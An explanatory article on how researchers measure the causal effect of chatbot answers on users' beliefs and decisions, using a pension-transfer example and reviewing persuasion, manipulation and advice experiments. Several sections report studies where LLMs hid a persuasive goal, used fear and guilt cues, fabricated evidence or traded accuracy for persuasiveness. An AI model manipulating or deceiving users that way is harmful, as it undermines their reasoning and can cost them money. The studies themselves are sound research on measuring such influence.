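# Measuring the causal effects of AI model outputs on users' beliefs and decisions

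## What it means for an AI answer to change someone's mind

An AI model's output has a causal effect on a user when the user then believes or does something they otherwise would not have. Claims that chatbots persuade voters, manipulate customers or hurt people with bad advice are claims about such effects. Political scientists, economists, computer scientists and AI companies run experiments to measure them. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of writing and use them to generate text.

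The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, cites many studies in which AI-generated text measurably changed people's opinions. In one of them, people changed their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after interacting with AI systems, and by 9 points after interacting with other people. There is much less evidence from everyday use than from the laboratory. We also cannot tell from a figure such as 17 points what in the conversation caused the change.

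Pension savings are a convenient example because people already consult chatbots about them. In April 2026, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK bank customers for the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, around a third of those who had shopped for a pension or an investment in the past year used AI to help. Across financial products, most people who used AI said they compared its advice with other information, and a quarter or fewer said they followed it. Only 40% of all respondents knew they would have no formal recourse if a general-purpose chatbot's investment advice went wrong.

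Suppose a few thousand savers each ask a chatbot whether to move their pension savings into a different fund. Some read that they should clearly move, while others read that moving might be worth considering. Three months later, some of the savers have moved their money. The question is what effect the chatbot, or its confident wording, had on their decisions.

### Potential outcomes and the average treatment effect

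When we say that the chatbot changed a saver's mind, we are comparing two states of the world, only one of which happens. The potential outcomes framework, a standard notation for causal claims in statistics, gives the outcome in each state a symbol. Let Tᵢ = 1 if person i uses the chatbot and Tᵢ = 0 if not. Then Yᵢ(1) is the outcome person i would have with the chatbot, and Yᵢ(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it. The outcome can be a belief, such as a rating from 0 to 100 of how good an idea it is to move the savings, or a decision, coded as 1 if the saver moves the money within three months and 0 if not.

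The effect on person i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe it, since a saver either used the chatbot before deciding or did not. Researchers therefore usually aim at a mean over many people, the average treatment effect (ATE), which Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, write as:

ATE = E[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Here E stands for the mean over people. Invented ratings for four savers show how it works.

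| Saver | Rating with chatbot, Yᵢ(1) | Rating without, Yᵢ(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The ATE is 10 points, although the chatbot does nothing to B and moves C by 20. Now let the savers choose for themselves, and suppose that A and B, who already lean towards moving, are the ones who open the chatbot. An observer sees a mean of 75 among users and 30 among non-users and may credit the chatbot with 45 points. Of those 45 points, 40 were there beforehand, as the gap between 70 and 30 in what the two pairs would have thought anyway. Only 5 are the chatbot's average effect on the people who used it. In symbols:

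E[Yᵢ | Tᵢ = 1] − E[Yᵢ | Tᵢ = 0] = E[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) | Tᵢ = 1] + (E[Yᵢ(0) | Tᵢ = 1] − E[Yᵢ(0) | Tᵢ = 0])

The term in round brackets is selection bias. Randomization removes it on average, because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on who was already leaning towards a move. There are six ways to give the chatbot to two of these four savers, and the resulting differences in means range from −25 to 45. Their average is exactly 10, the ATE. The range is wide because chance imbalances can be large in groups this small. These imbalances shrink as the groups grow, which is why experiments need hundreds or thousands of participants.

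The selection problem is acute in chat logs because the user writes the prompt, and the prompt shapes the answer. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended a larger share of equities to men than to women. By randomizing the gender label on the prompts, the researchers traced two-thirds of the gap to differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third to the model's different treatment of otherwise identical prompts. Users' confidence could easily shape answers through their prompts too. If savers who have already decided to move their money ask blunter questions and get blunter replies, they will move it more often than other savers, even if the wording of the replies has no effect on them.

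### What an ordinary experiment assumes

Estimating an ATE from a randomized experiment requires three assumptions, which Egami and colleagues set out. One is the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), that each person's response depends only on that person's own treatment: Yᵢ(T₁, …, Tₙ) = Yᵢ(Tᵢ). It fails if a saver who has the chatbot passes its advice on to a spouse in the group without it.

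SUTVA also rules out hidden versions of the treatment, which chatbots constantly create by answering the same request in different ways. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two OpenAI models 100 times each to divide a pension balance among eleven investment products, using the same request every time. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio 32 times, and GPT-4o gave its most common one 16 times. A researcher can pick one answer and show it to everyone in a group, as Choi and colleagues did with the most common portfolios, but the result then applies to those particular answers. Alternatively, the researcher can define the treatment as access to the chatbot, and the ATE then averages over whatever answers the chatbot tends to give.

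The assumption of random assignment is called ignorability: Yᵢ(t) ⫫ Tᵢ for every treatment t. This means that what a person would do under each treatment is statistically independent of the treatment they get. In the table above, self-selection broke this condition because the savers with high ratings chose the chatbot.

Positivity requires that every treatment has some chance of occurring, that is, Pr(Tᵢ = t) > 0 for every t. If a chatbot always hedges when users mention that they are close to retirement, researchers cannot learn from its logs how a confident answer would affect those users. A properly randomized experiment guarantees ignorability and positivity by design, but not SUTVA. Researchers have to protect SUTVA by keeping participants apart and stating exactly what the treatment is.

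### Three questions about one answer

"Did the chatbot change people's minds?" can mean three different things, and each calls for its own comparison.

Testing whether using the system changes the outcome at all requires a comparison group without the system, and the result depends on what that group gets instead. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, included a task similar to the pension case. Participants divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and then divided it again. In between, some chatted with an LLM instructed to promote one of the funds, while the others turned over information cards that favoured one fund. Those who chatted were more likely to switch sides in the direction the material favoured, and more likely to stake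 bonus money on their strategy. This is the effect of a one-sided chatbot compared with one-sided cards. The chatbot's effect compared with no information could be larger or smaller.

A regulator or a developer may instead ask whether one system changes the outcome more than another. Choi and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical balance among the eleven products, saw either GPT-4 Turbo's aggressive portfolio or GPT-4o's conservative one, assigned at random, and could then revise their choice. The researchers scored every chosen portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. The two groups' final portfolios were 0.37 apart (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43), a little over a third of the difference between the two recommendations.

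Everyone in that experiment received AI advice. After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, but some of them might have done so simply because they got a second chance. Estimating how many would require a group that got the same chance without advice. The 0.37 figure is also not a general comparison of GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o, since each model contributed only one portfolio.

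Comparisons of this kind, with or without a rival system, measure a system effect, which is the difference in an outcome caused by assigning people to one model, prompt or conversation rather than to another or to none. Buyers and regulators need this information to choose between products as they are, but it gives developers little guidance on what to change.

A feature effect is the difference in an outcome caused by one property of a text, with its other properties held constant. For example, fewer savers might move their pensions if a chatbot gave the same advice in a less confident tone. Choi and colleagues came close to measuring a feature effect when they added a short rationale to the recommendation for half of the participants and left the numbers unchanged. About 41% of the difference in advice carried through to final choices with the rationale and 32% without it, but the sample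 was too small to distinguish this gap from chance. The rationale also changed more than one property of the text, since it added reasons, length and perhaps a reassuring tone.

### Why the effect of a single property is hardest to measure

Everyone treated in a drug trial gets the same pill, but almost no two chatbot users read the same answer. If the model could choose between two wordings at just fifty places, an answer would have 2⁵⁰ possible versions, more than a thousand trillion. A researcher can learn almost nothing about the average effect of an answer that only one person has read. Egami and colleagues describe the same problem with the biographies of political candidates. Each biography is unique, so researchers study the effect of something that many of them share, such as a background in law.

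Identifying such a shared property requires a rule that turns each text into a few coded features (a codebook function, written g). *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used a simple rule for confidence, based on hedging words such as "might" and "possibly" and markers of certainty such as "clearly" and "proven". The 304 participants judged factual claims and matters of opinion before and after reading AI responses with different levels of confidence and detail. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also shifted the strength of people's beliefs, but led fewer people to change sides. These findings concern confidence as the paper defined it. The reply "Move it today" contains neither a hedge nor a marker of certainty, yet many savers would find it very confident. A different rule would sort the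 same answers differently and could produce a different effect.

Researchers also cannot change the property on its own. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), use the term latent treatment for a property that researchers can manipulate only by manipulating the text. A researcher who tells a chatbot to sound confident may get answers that are also shorter and that leave out the warning about exit fees. *The Confounder Trap* (2026), a paper on causal inference with text, distinguishes in general terms between assigning a label such as "confident" to a text, which may change its other attributes, and a feature effect, which requires those attributes to stay fixed.

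Fong and Grimmer's notation makes the requirement exact. Let Zᵢ = 1 if the answer that person i reads is confident by the coding rule, and Zᵢ = 0 if it is not. Let Bᵢ stand for everything else in the answer that affects readers, including whatever the analyst has not coded. The outcome is then Yᵢ(z, b), and the feature effect is:

Σ_b E[Yᵢ(1, b) − Yᵢ(0, b)] × Pr(Bᵢ = b)

The effect is the average change from switching the confidence on and off while the rest of the answer stays at b, averaged over all the forms that the rest of the answer takes. Randomizing which saver reads which answer makes the readers comparable, but it does not ensure that b is the same in the confident and hedged answers.

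### Persuasion, manipulation and advice harm

Researchers have to record different things depending on which term they use for an AI's influence. Akbulut and colleagues adopt a definition of persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. To show that persuasion worked, a researcher needs only a measured belief or action and a comparison group. For example, a chatbot that uses accurate figures on fees to convince savers to move their pensions has persuaded them.

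Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for instance with a false claim that an offer closes tonight. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a special case. Showing that a chatbot manipulated someone requires examining what it wrote, not just whether the person's belief changed. Researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so any count of manipulative messages depends on a coding rule that others could dispute.

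A model that uses manipulative cues more often does not necessarily change people's minds more. In their experiments on public policy, Akbulut and colleagues counted eight such cues, including appeals to fear and guilt. The cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Both versions of the model moved people more than the information cards did on most measures, but there was no significant difference between the two versions. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act also requires evidence about results, since it prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

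Advice harm occurs when a user ends up worse off, in money, health or some other interest, than they would have been without the advice or with different advice. Measuring it requires a record of what happened and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Surveys seldom provide that estimate. PBS News' *take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a Pearl.com poll of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Some of them would have lost money on their own judgement, and the figure leaves out any gains by other users.

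Neither user satisfaction nor a change in behaviour is enough to show that an AI answer helped someone. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and Sanz-Cruzado, 2025) found that people were more satisfied with LLM advisers that had an extroverted persona, even though those advisers gave worse advice. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the aggressive recommendation led people to take on more risk for a higher expected return, with no detectable difference in return per unit of risk. Whether that would harm a real saver depends on how large a loss the saver could bear and how markets perform before retirement.

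## Experiments that randomize models and prompts

Researchers who want to estimate a system effect might send a random half of their pension savers to a chatbot that recommends moving their money, and the other half to a chatbot that talks about cats. They usually record each person's opinion beforehand as well, and fit a regression:

Yᵢ = α + τTᵢ + βXᵢ + εᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the saver's rating after the conversation, Xᵢ is the rating before it, and Tᵢ is 1 for savers who got the pension chatbot and 0 for the others. εᵢ is the part of the rating that the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient τ estimates the ATE. People's earlier opinions predict much of their later ones, so including Xᵢ makes the estimate more precise. The meaning of τ depends on what the savers with Tᵢ = 0 did instead.

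### What the comparison group does instead

If the comparison group does nothing, τ covers everything that comes with a conversation: the arguments, but also ten minutes of thinking about the topic and the experience of talking to an AI. An unrelated chat takes some of this out. Let p stand for a persuasive conversation, u for an unrelated one and 0 for none. Then:

E[Y(p) − Y(0)] = E[Y(p) − Y(u)] + E[Y(u) − Y(0)]

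The last term is the effect of chatting with an AI, regardless of topic. Researchers who study persuasion normally want to exclude it, so they estimate the middle term. A company deciding whether to put a chatbot on its website needs the total effect, on the left.

The largest experiments on AI persuasion so far use chats about unrelated topics as a control. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had most of their control group talk to an LLM about pets, phones, books or working from home. They also had some participants read a single 200-word persuasive message. Relative to the control group, a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by about 9. The 2.9-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of interaction,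 because people who chatted for nine minutes also read much more than 200 words.

Comparing AI with human writers is a more demanding test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants discussed a UK policy with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

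| What the comparison group got | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Unrelated chat with GPT-4o | about 13 |
| Conversation with a random online worker | 8.2 |
| Conversation with a professional canvasser | 5.9 |
| Conversation with a top performer from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Conversation with an elite debater | 4.6 |
| Conversation with an AI held to human speed and message length | 4.2 |

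The AI systems and their instructions were much the same in every row. The first row is the relevant one for concerns about bots in places where nobody campaigns today. If bots would replace human campaigners, the rows with human persuaders are relevant.

The fourth experiment measured people's decisions about how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the difference of 14.7 pence, because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI would be about twice as effective if the canvassers' true effect were near the top of that interval, and more than ten times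 as effective if it were near the bottom.

Researchers can also keep the conversation and remove only the instruction to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, told an AI to provide relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade. Belief fell by 11.6 points between the start and the end of the conversation, though this change could include the effect of answering the same question twice. The drop differed by only 0.55 points from the drop in the group whose AI was trying to persuade (95% credible interval −3.7 to 4.9), which suggests that the instruction to persuade added little.

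Some experiments compare their results with a calculated benchmark. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose among five books under five conditions, and the share who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22.4% to 61.1%. The paper tests each share against 20%, the share expected if people chose at random. This benchmark is fair only if the sponsored book was no more attractive than the others to begin with. The gap of almost 39 percentage points between the highest and lowest conditions doesn't depend on this assumption.

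### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults from Prolific, a platform for recruiting survey participants. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part more than once, so the number of different people was 42,357. Each participant answered three questions about a policy, explained their view in writing, had a conversation of two to ten turns with an AI, and then answered the same three questions again. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant full agreement with the position the AI defended.

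For each persuasive conversation, a computer randomly chose the issue, the model, whether the model received information about the participant and, in the later experiments, whether the model had extra help to make it persuasive. In most conditions it also randomly chose one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The others added a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, listening first and arguing later ("deep canvassing"), or providing facts and evidence.

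This is a factorial design, which allows many comparisons within one sample. To estimate the effect of the information prompt, the researchers compared everyone who got it with everyone who got the basic prompt, whatever model they talked to. The result is an average over the models in the experiment, so a different set of models could give a different average.

In most of the data, the average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to the control group. The paper's abstract gives the gains from particular methods as percentages, which are easier to interpret next to the effects in points. The gains were "as much as 51%" for post-training and 27% for prompting. Post-training is any training after a model has learned from its initial mass of text.

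| Change to the system | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of the basic prompt | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Reward model added to two open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Ten times more computing power in training (projection) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Personal information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

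The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least twelve candidate replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted effect. According to the preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), this raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained far less. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

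The biggest difference came from post-training that the researchers did not control. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI had changed the model's post-training in ways that outsiders cannot see, so we cannot explain the effect of switching versions, although we have a good estimate of its size.

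Randomly assigning models to people does not isolate the effect of model size, because large models usually differ from small ones in their post-training too. The researchers therefore gave ten open models the same conversational training. Among these, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 1.8 more points of persuasion. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was 0.3 points, and the interval included zero.

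Personalization did less than many people had feared, whether it involved putting users' views into the prompt, training models on personalized conversations or giving personal details to the reward model. No method produced a gain of more than one point. The average gain was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), which is good evidence that the effect is small, at least for these methods and this kind of information.

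To see how persuasive the methods could be together, the researchers trained a model to predict which combinations would be most persuasive, and tested it on conversations not used in training. The 500 conversations selected by the model moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

An LLM with web search rated 30% of the factual claims in those conversations as inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation. Individual methods also reduced accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but 2.2 percentage points less accurate.

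The researchers found no evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones. In one condition, they told the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would help. Its claims were 2.5 percentage points less accurate than under the ordinary information prompt, and it was no more persuasive. This is a weak test of lying because accuracy changed so little. But the researchers also found no sign that conditions with more false claims were more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims.

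Even in a randomized experiment, these comparisons can be biased if people leave before the end. In the second experiment, 4.9% of the participants assigned to GPT-4.5 left before the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the AI annoyed the people who left, its estimated effect would be too large. The researchers repeated their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results hardly changed.

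### Voters and candidates

On the same day in December 2025, Nature published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues, including some of the same researchers. In its main experiment, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The researchers randomly assigned the AI to support either the participant's own candidate or the other one (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). Conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. People who had opposed that candidate moved more than people who already supported them.

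Other experiments found larger effects. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports shifts of roughly 10 points towards the less favoured candidate among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit effects. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a Cornell summary of both papers, highlights a shift of 10 points or more "in many cases". That figure describes people on the opposing side and is well above the average effect in the US presidential experiment.

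When an experiment compares two chatbots that argue for opposing sides, the difference between the groups combines the effects of both. If one chatbot moves people 2 points towards Harris and the other moves them 2 points towards Trump, the groups end up 4 points apart, which is twice the effect of either chatbot. Similarly, in the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, the gap between the groups given aggressive and conservative recommendations shouldn't be read as the effect of one type of recommendation.

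The US result also does not show that the models in this study were worse persuaders than those in the Science paper. Opinions about Harris and Trump were probably firmer than opinions about an average UK policy, and the conversations were shorter. Participants in the voter study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas the models in the Science study were prompted to hide that goal. Experiments in 2026 produced conflicting results on how much such a warning matters. *Just the Facts* found no detectable reduction in persuasion when participants knew of the AI's intention. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used 60 of the political positions from the Science study, reports that disclosure reduced persuasion.

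### Does information density explain persuasion?

In the best-known conclusion of their Science paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues argue that AI persuades by packing conversations with information. They define information density as the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation, so a longer conversation can score higher without containing more claims per word. GPT-4o extracted the 466,769 claims from the transcripts. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average counts of two professional fact-checkers.

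Several results link persuasion to the number of claims a model makes. The information prompt was the most persuasive of the eight and produced the most claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. Across prompts, the correlation between number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but the interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Participants' ratings of how much they had learned showed a similar pattern.

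The researchers also estimate that density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. In a press summary, *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, Beckwith writes that roughly half of the variance "could be traced to this single factor". This variance is between the average effects of different models, prompts and training methods, so it leaves out most of the reasons why one person changes their mind and another does not.

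The researchers randomized issues, models, prompts, training methods and personalization, but they only counted the claims afterwards, so density itself was not randomized. They point out that random prompts create variation in density unrelated to who the participants are. That is true, and it means the correlation across prompts can't be explained by more open-minded users drawing more facts out of the AI. But to interpret 0.30 points as the effect of one more claim, we also have to assume that the prompts influence opinions only through the number of claims.

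The wording of the information prompt makes it hard to believe that the prompt persuades people only by adding claims. It instructs the model to lead with its most compelling evidence and focus on facts the user is unlikely to know. It also calls for analogies, answers to common misconceptions, citations of studies and experts, and a logical case instead of emotional appeals, all presented "clearly and authoritatively". Any of these could make a response more persuasive without adding claims.

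In a hypothetical example, suppose the prompt adds 15 claims and an authoritative tone, and persuasion rises by 4.5 points. The data would look the same whether each claim added 0.30 points and the tone added nothing, or each claim added 0.10 points and the tone added 3. To separate these effects, researchers would need to randomly assign texts that differ in their number of claims but match in tone, length, novelty and quality of argument.

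A fixed effect per claim seems too simple to explain the paper's results. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would add about 0.35 points of persuasion, but the actual gain was 2.32. Perhaps the first few claims in a conversation matter much more than the twentieth, or perhaps the reward model chose replies that were better in other ways. In a separate analysis that allowed for inaccurate claims, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 to 1.21 points, depending on the experiment.

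The randomization does establish that telling these models to use information made them more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, by 2.3 points on average. The paper's results section says only that the evidence suggests density is a key variable, while its discussion says the researchers "uncovered a key mechanism". The researchers add that storytelling or deep canvassing might work better when humans do it, and that their participants were not a representative sample. They also doubt that many people would sit through long political conversations with an AI outside a paid survey.

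Lin and colleagues' voter study offers similar evidence. Vargiu and Nai report that, among 27 rhetorical strategies the AI used, supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. This is again a correlation with something the AI did during the conversation. In a more direct test, the model became far less persuasive when the researchers prevented it from using facts, according to an account on the website The Good Men Project. But the model then had to fill its messages with something else, so this test also changed more than the number of claims.

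### Limiting what the AI can write

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues came closer to manipulating the quantity of information. They made some AI systems write messages about as long as the elite debaters' messages and wait about as long before sending them. The average message shrank from 294 words to 55, and the average delay rose from less than a second to 92 seconds. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), which made it about as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching.

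If the missing claims caused the whole drop, each accounted for about 0.17 points, a little over half of the earlier estimate. Diminishing returns could explain the lower figure, and the researchers plot claims on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. But the restriction also changed message length and the pace of the conversation. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, by between 6 and 7 points, but found the AI more human.

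The researchers give two more reasons to focus on claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion well (R² = 0.89), and the number of claims was a better predictor than the number of words when both were in the same statistical model. But the researchers say they cannot tell why claims matter. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, whatever the arguments are. A developer who wanted to make a chatbot less persuasive would need to know which explanation is right.

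*Just the Facts* varied the prompt, which partly separates the effect of using facts from the effect of using many of them. The only alternative prompt that clearly changed the result told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Asking for short replies cut the AI's words per conversation from 1,226 to 588 and its claims by about a third, to 17.7, with no credible loss of persuasion. This is at most weak evidence against the idea that persuasion depends simply on the number of claims, because losing about nine claims at 0.30 points each would reduce the effect by less than 3 points, and the intervals the paper gives for two of its other prompts extend about 4 points in either direction.

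All these estimates are also specific to the models tested, because a newer model can produce very different text from the same prompt. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a chatbot given the Science study's persuasion prompt made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in that study. The paper suggests the newer model as the most obvious explanation but notes that the comparison was not controlled. The Science study's average also includes small models and prompts that did not ask for facts.

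## Measuring beliefs, decisions and harm

Suppose a chatbot raises our savers' average rating of a pension transfer from 50 to 58. We can't tell from those 8 points whether anyone moved their money, whether the savers still liked the idea a month later, or whether the transfer was good for them. Most of the persuasion results in the previous section are ratings like this, taken minutes after a conversation. Researchers who study advice and manipulation have tried harder to find out what people do afterwards and how it turns out for them.

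### From ratings to behaviour

People use an agreement scale to mark how far they support a statement, usually from 0 to 100. These scales pick up small changes, and researchers can use the same one for hundreds of issues. But a point has no fixed meaning. An average rise of 8 points could come from every saver moving by 8 or from one saver in ten moving by 80, and the two would probably lead to very different numbers of transfers.

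A stated probability refers to a claim that someone can check. A saver might say there is a 70% chance that the new fund charges lower fees, and the fee tables will show whether it does. The probability doesn't measure how much the saver cares about fees. Two people who agree about the fees may still choose different funds because one is more afraid of losses.

Confidence is how sure people are of an answer they have already given, and it can rise without the answer getting better. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 Americans make decisions with and without a chatbot's advice. Chatting raised confidence by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 in tasks that depended on personal preferences (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). In the tasks with a correct answer, accuracy also rose by 0.12 standard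 deviations. In the preference tasks, nobody can check whether the extra confidence was justified.

Putting money at stake makes it costly to state an opinion one doesn't hold, but the sums are usually small, and it isn't always clear what a bet measures. In the investment task by Akbulut and colleagues, participants could stake a bonus (£1 in the UK) on how they had split their money between the stable fund and the risky one. Of those who had talked to an AI with a hidden goal, 59.9% did so, compared with 52.1% of those who had read information cards. This bet measures people's willingness to back their plan, whatever it was, because it was open both to someone the AI had talked into the risky fund and to someone it had confirmed in the stable one.

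Later behaviour is closest to what we want to know. A pension provider's records would show which savers transferred their pensions, although not why. Researchers rarely have such records, so they tend to ask people what they did, or give them a chance to act at the end of the experiment.

The choice of outcome can greatly change the apparent size of an effect. In their policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues recorded changes of opinion, then gave participants the chance to sign a petition and to donate from their bonus to a campaign group. The AI in this table had a hidden goal but was not instructed to use manipulative cues.

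| Outcome | Information cards | AI | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 31.5% | 45.7% | 14.2 |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 5.2 |
| Gave up some of their bonus | 12.1% | 14.6% | 2.5 |

The difference in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. The rows aren't strictly comparable, since only people who began on the opposite side could change sides, while everyone could sign or donate. The petition and the campaign group also matched the participant's final opinion. Even so, reporting only the first row would give a very different impression from reporting only the last.

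### Moving without changing sides

Even two measures taken from the same slider can disagree. In the experiment on confidence and detail by Wu and colleagues, participants rated each claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. The researchers subtracted 50 from each rating, so that its sign shows which side a person is on and its size shows how strongly. If x is the rating before the response, x′ the rating after it, and a is 1 or −1 depending on the side the AI takes, then:

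belief shift = a(x′ − x)

belief switch = 1 if x and x′ have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise

Three invented savers, all reading an AI response in favour of moving their pensions, show how far these can come apart.

| Saver | Before | After | Belief shift | Changed sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | −40 | −10 | 30 | No |
| F | −2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| G | 20 | 45 | 25 | No |

The AI had its largest effect on E, who is still against the transfer. F barely moved but is the only one to change sides. The slider in the experiment could not be set to 50, so undecided people had to start on one side, and a small shift could count as a change of sides.

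The average belief shift was 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after highly confident ones. The neutral tone roughly doubled the odds of changing sides compared with hedging, while the highly confident tone made no detectable difference. Recording only changes of side might have led researchers to conclude that sounding certain is no more persuasive than hedging. Part of the contrast could arise because a yes-or-no outcome carries less information than a slider. But the pattern would also make sense if very assertive answers strengthened the views of people who already agreed and put off some of those who didn't.

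Participants also had to say which side they thought the AI was on, and they were wrong in 9.8% of trials. They moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3% of trials, but away from the position they believed it had taken in only 12.2%, so coding the outcome by the AI's actual position counts some misreadings as resistance to its advice.

### Two to three weeks later

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a trial of personal advice and followed up with participants after their conversations. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to nine groups, who all talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it gave specific or general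 advice, and whether it had personal details about the user. The control group talked about hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% still reported following the advice.

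The 75.6% who followed the AI's advice may include people who had already decided to do what it recommended, such as seeing a doctor, so the figure doesn't measure the share whose behaviour the chatbot changed. The 16-point difference is between randomized groups, but it compares advice about illness or work with advice about topics such as gardening. To estimate an effect on behaviour, researchers would have to ask both groups about the same action, such as whether they had booked an appointment.

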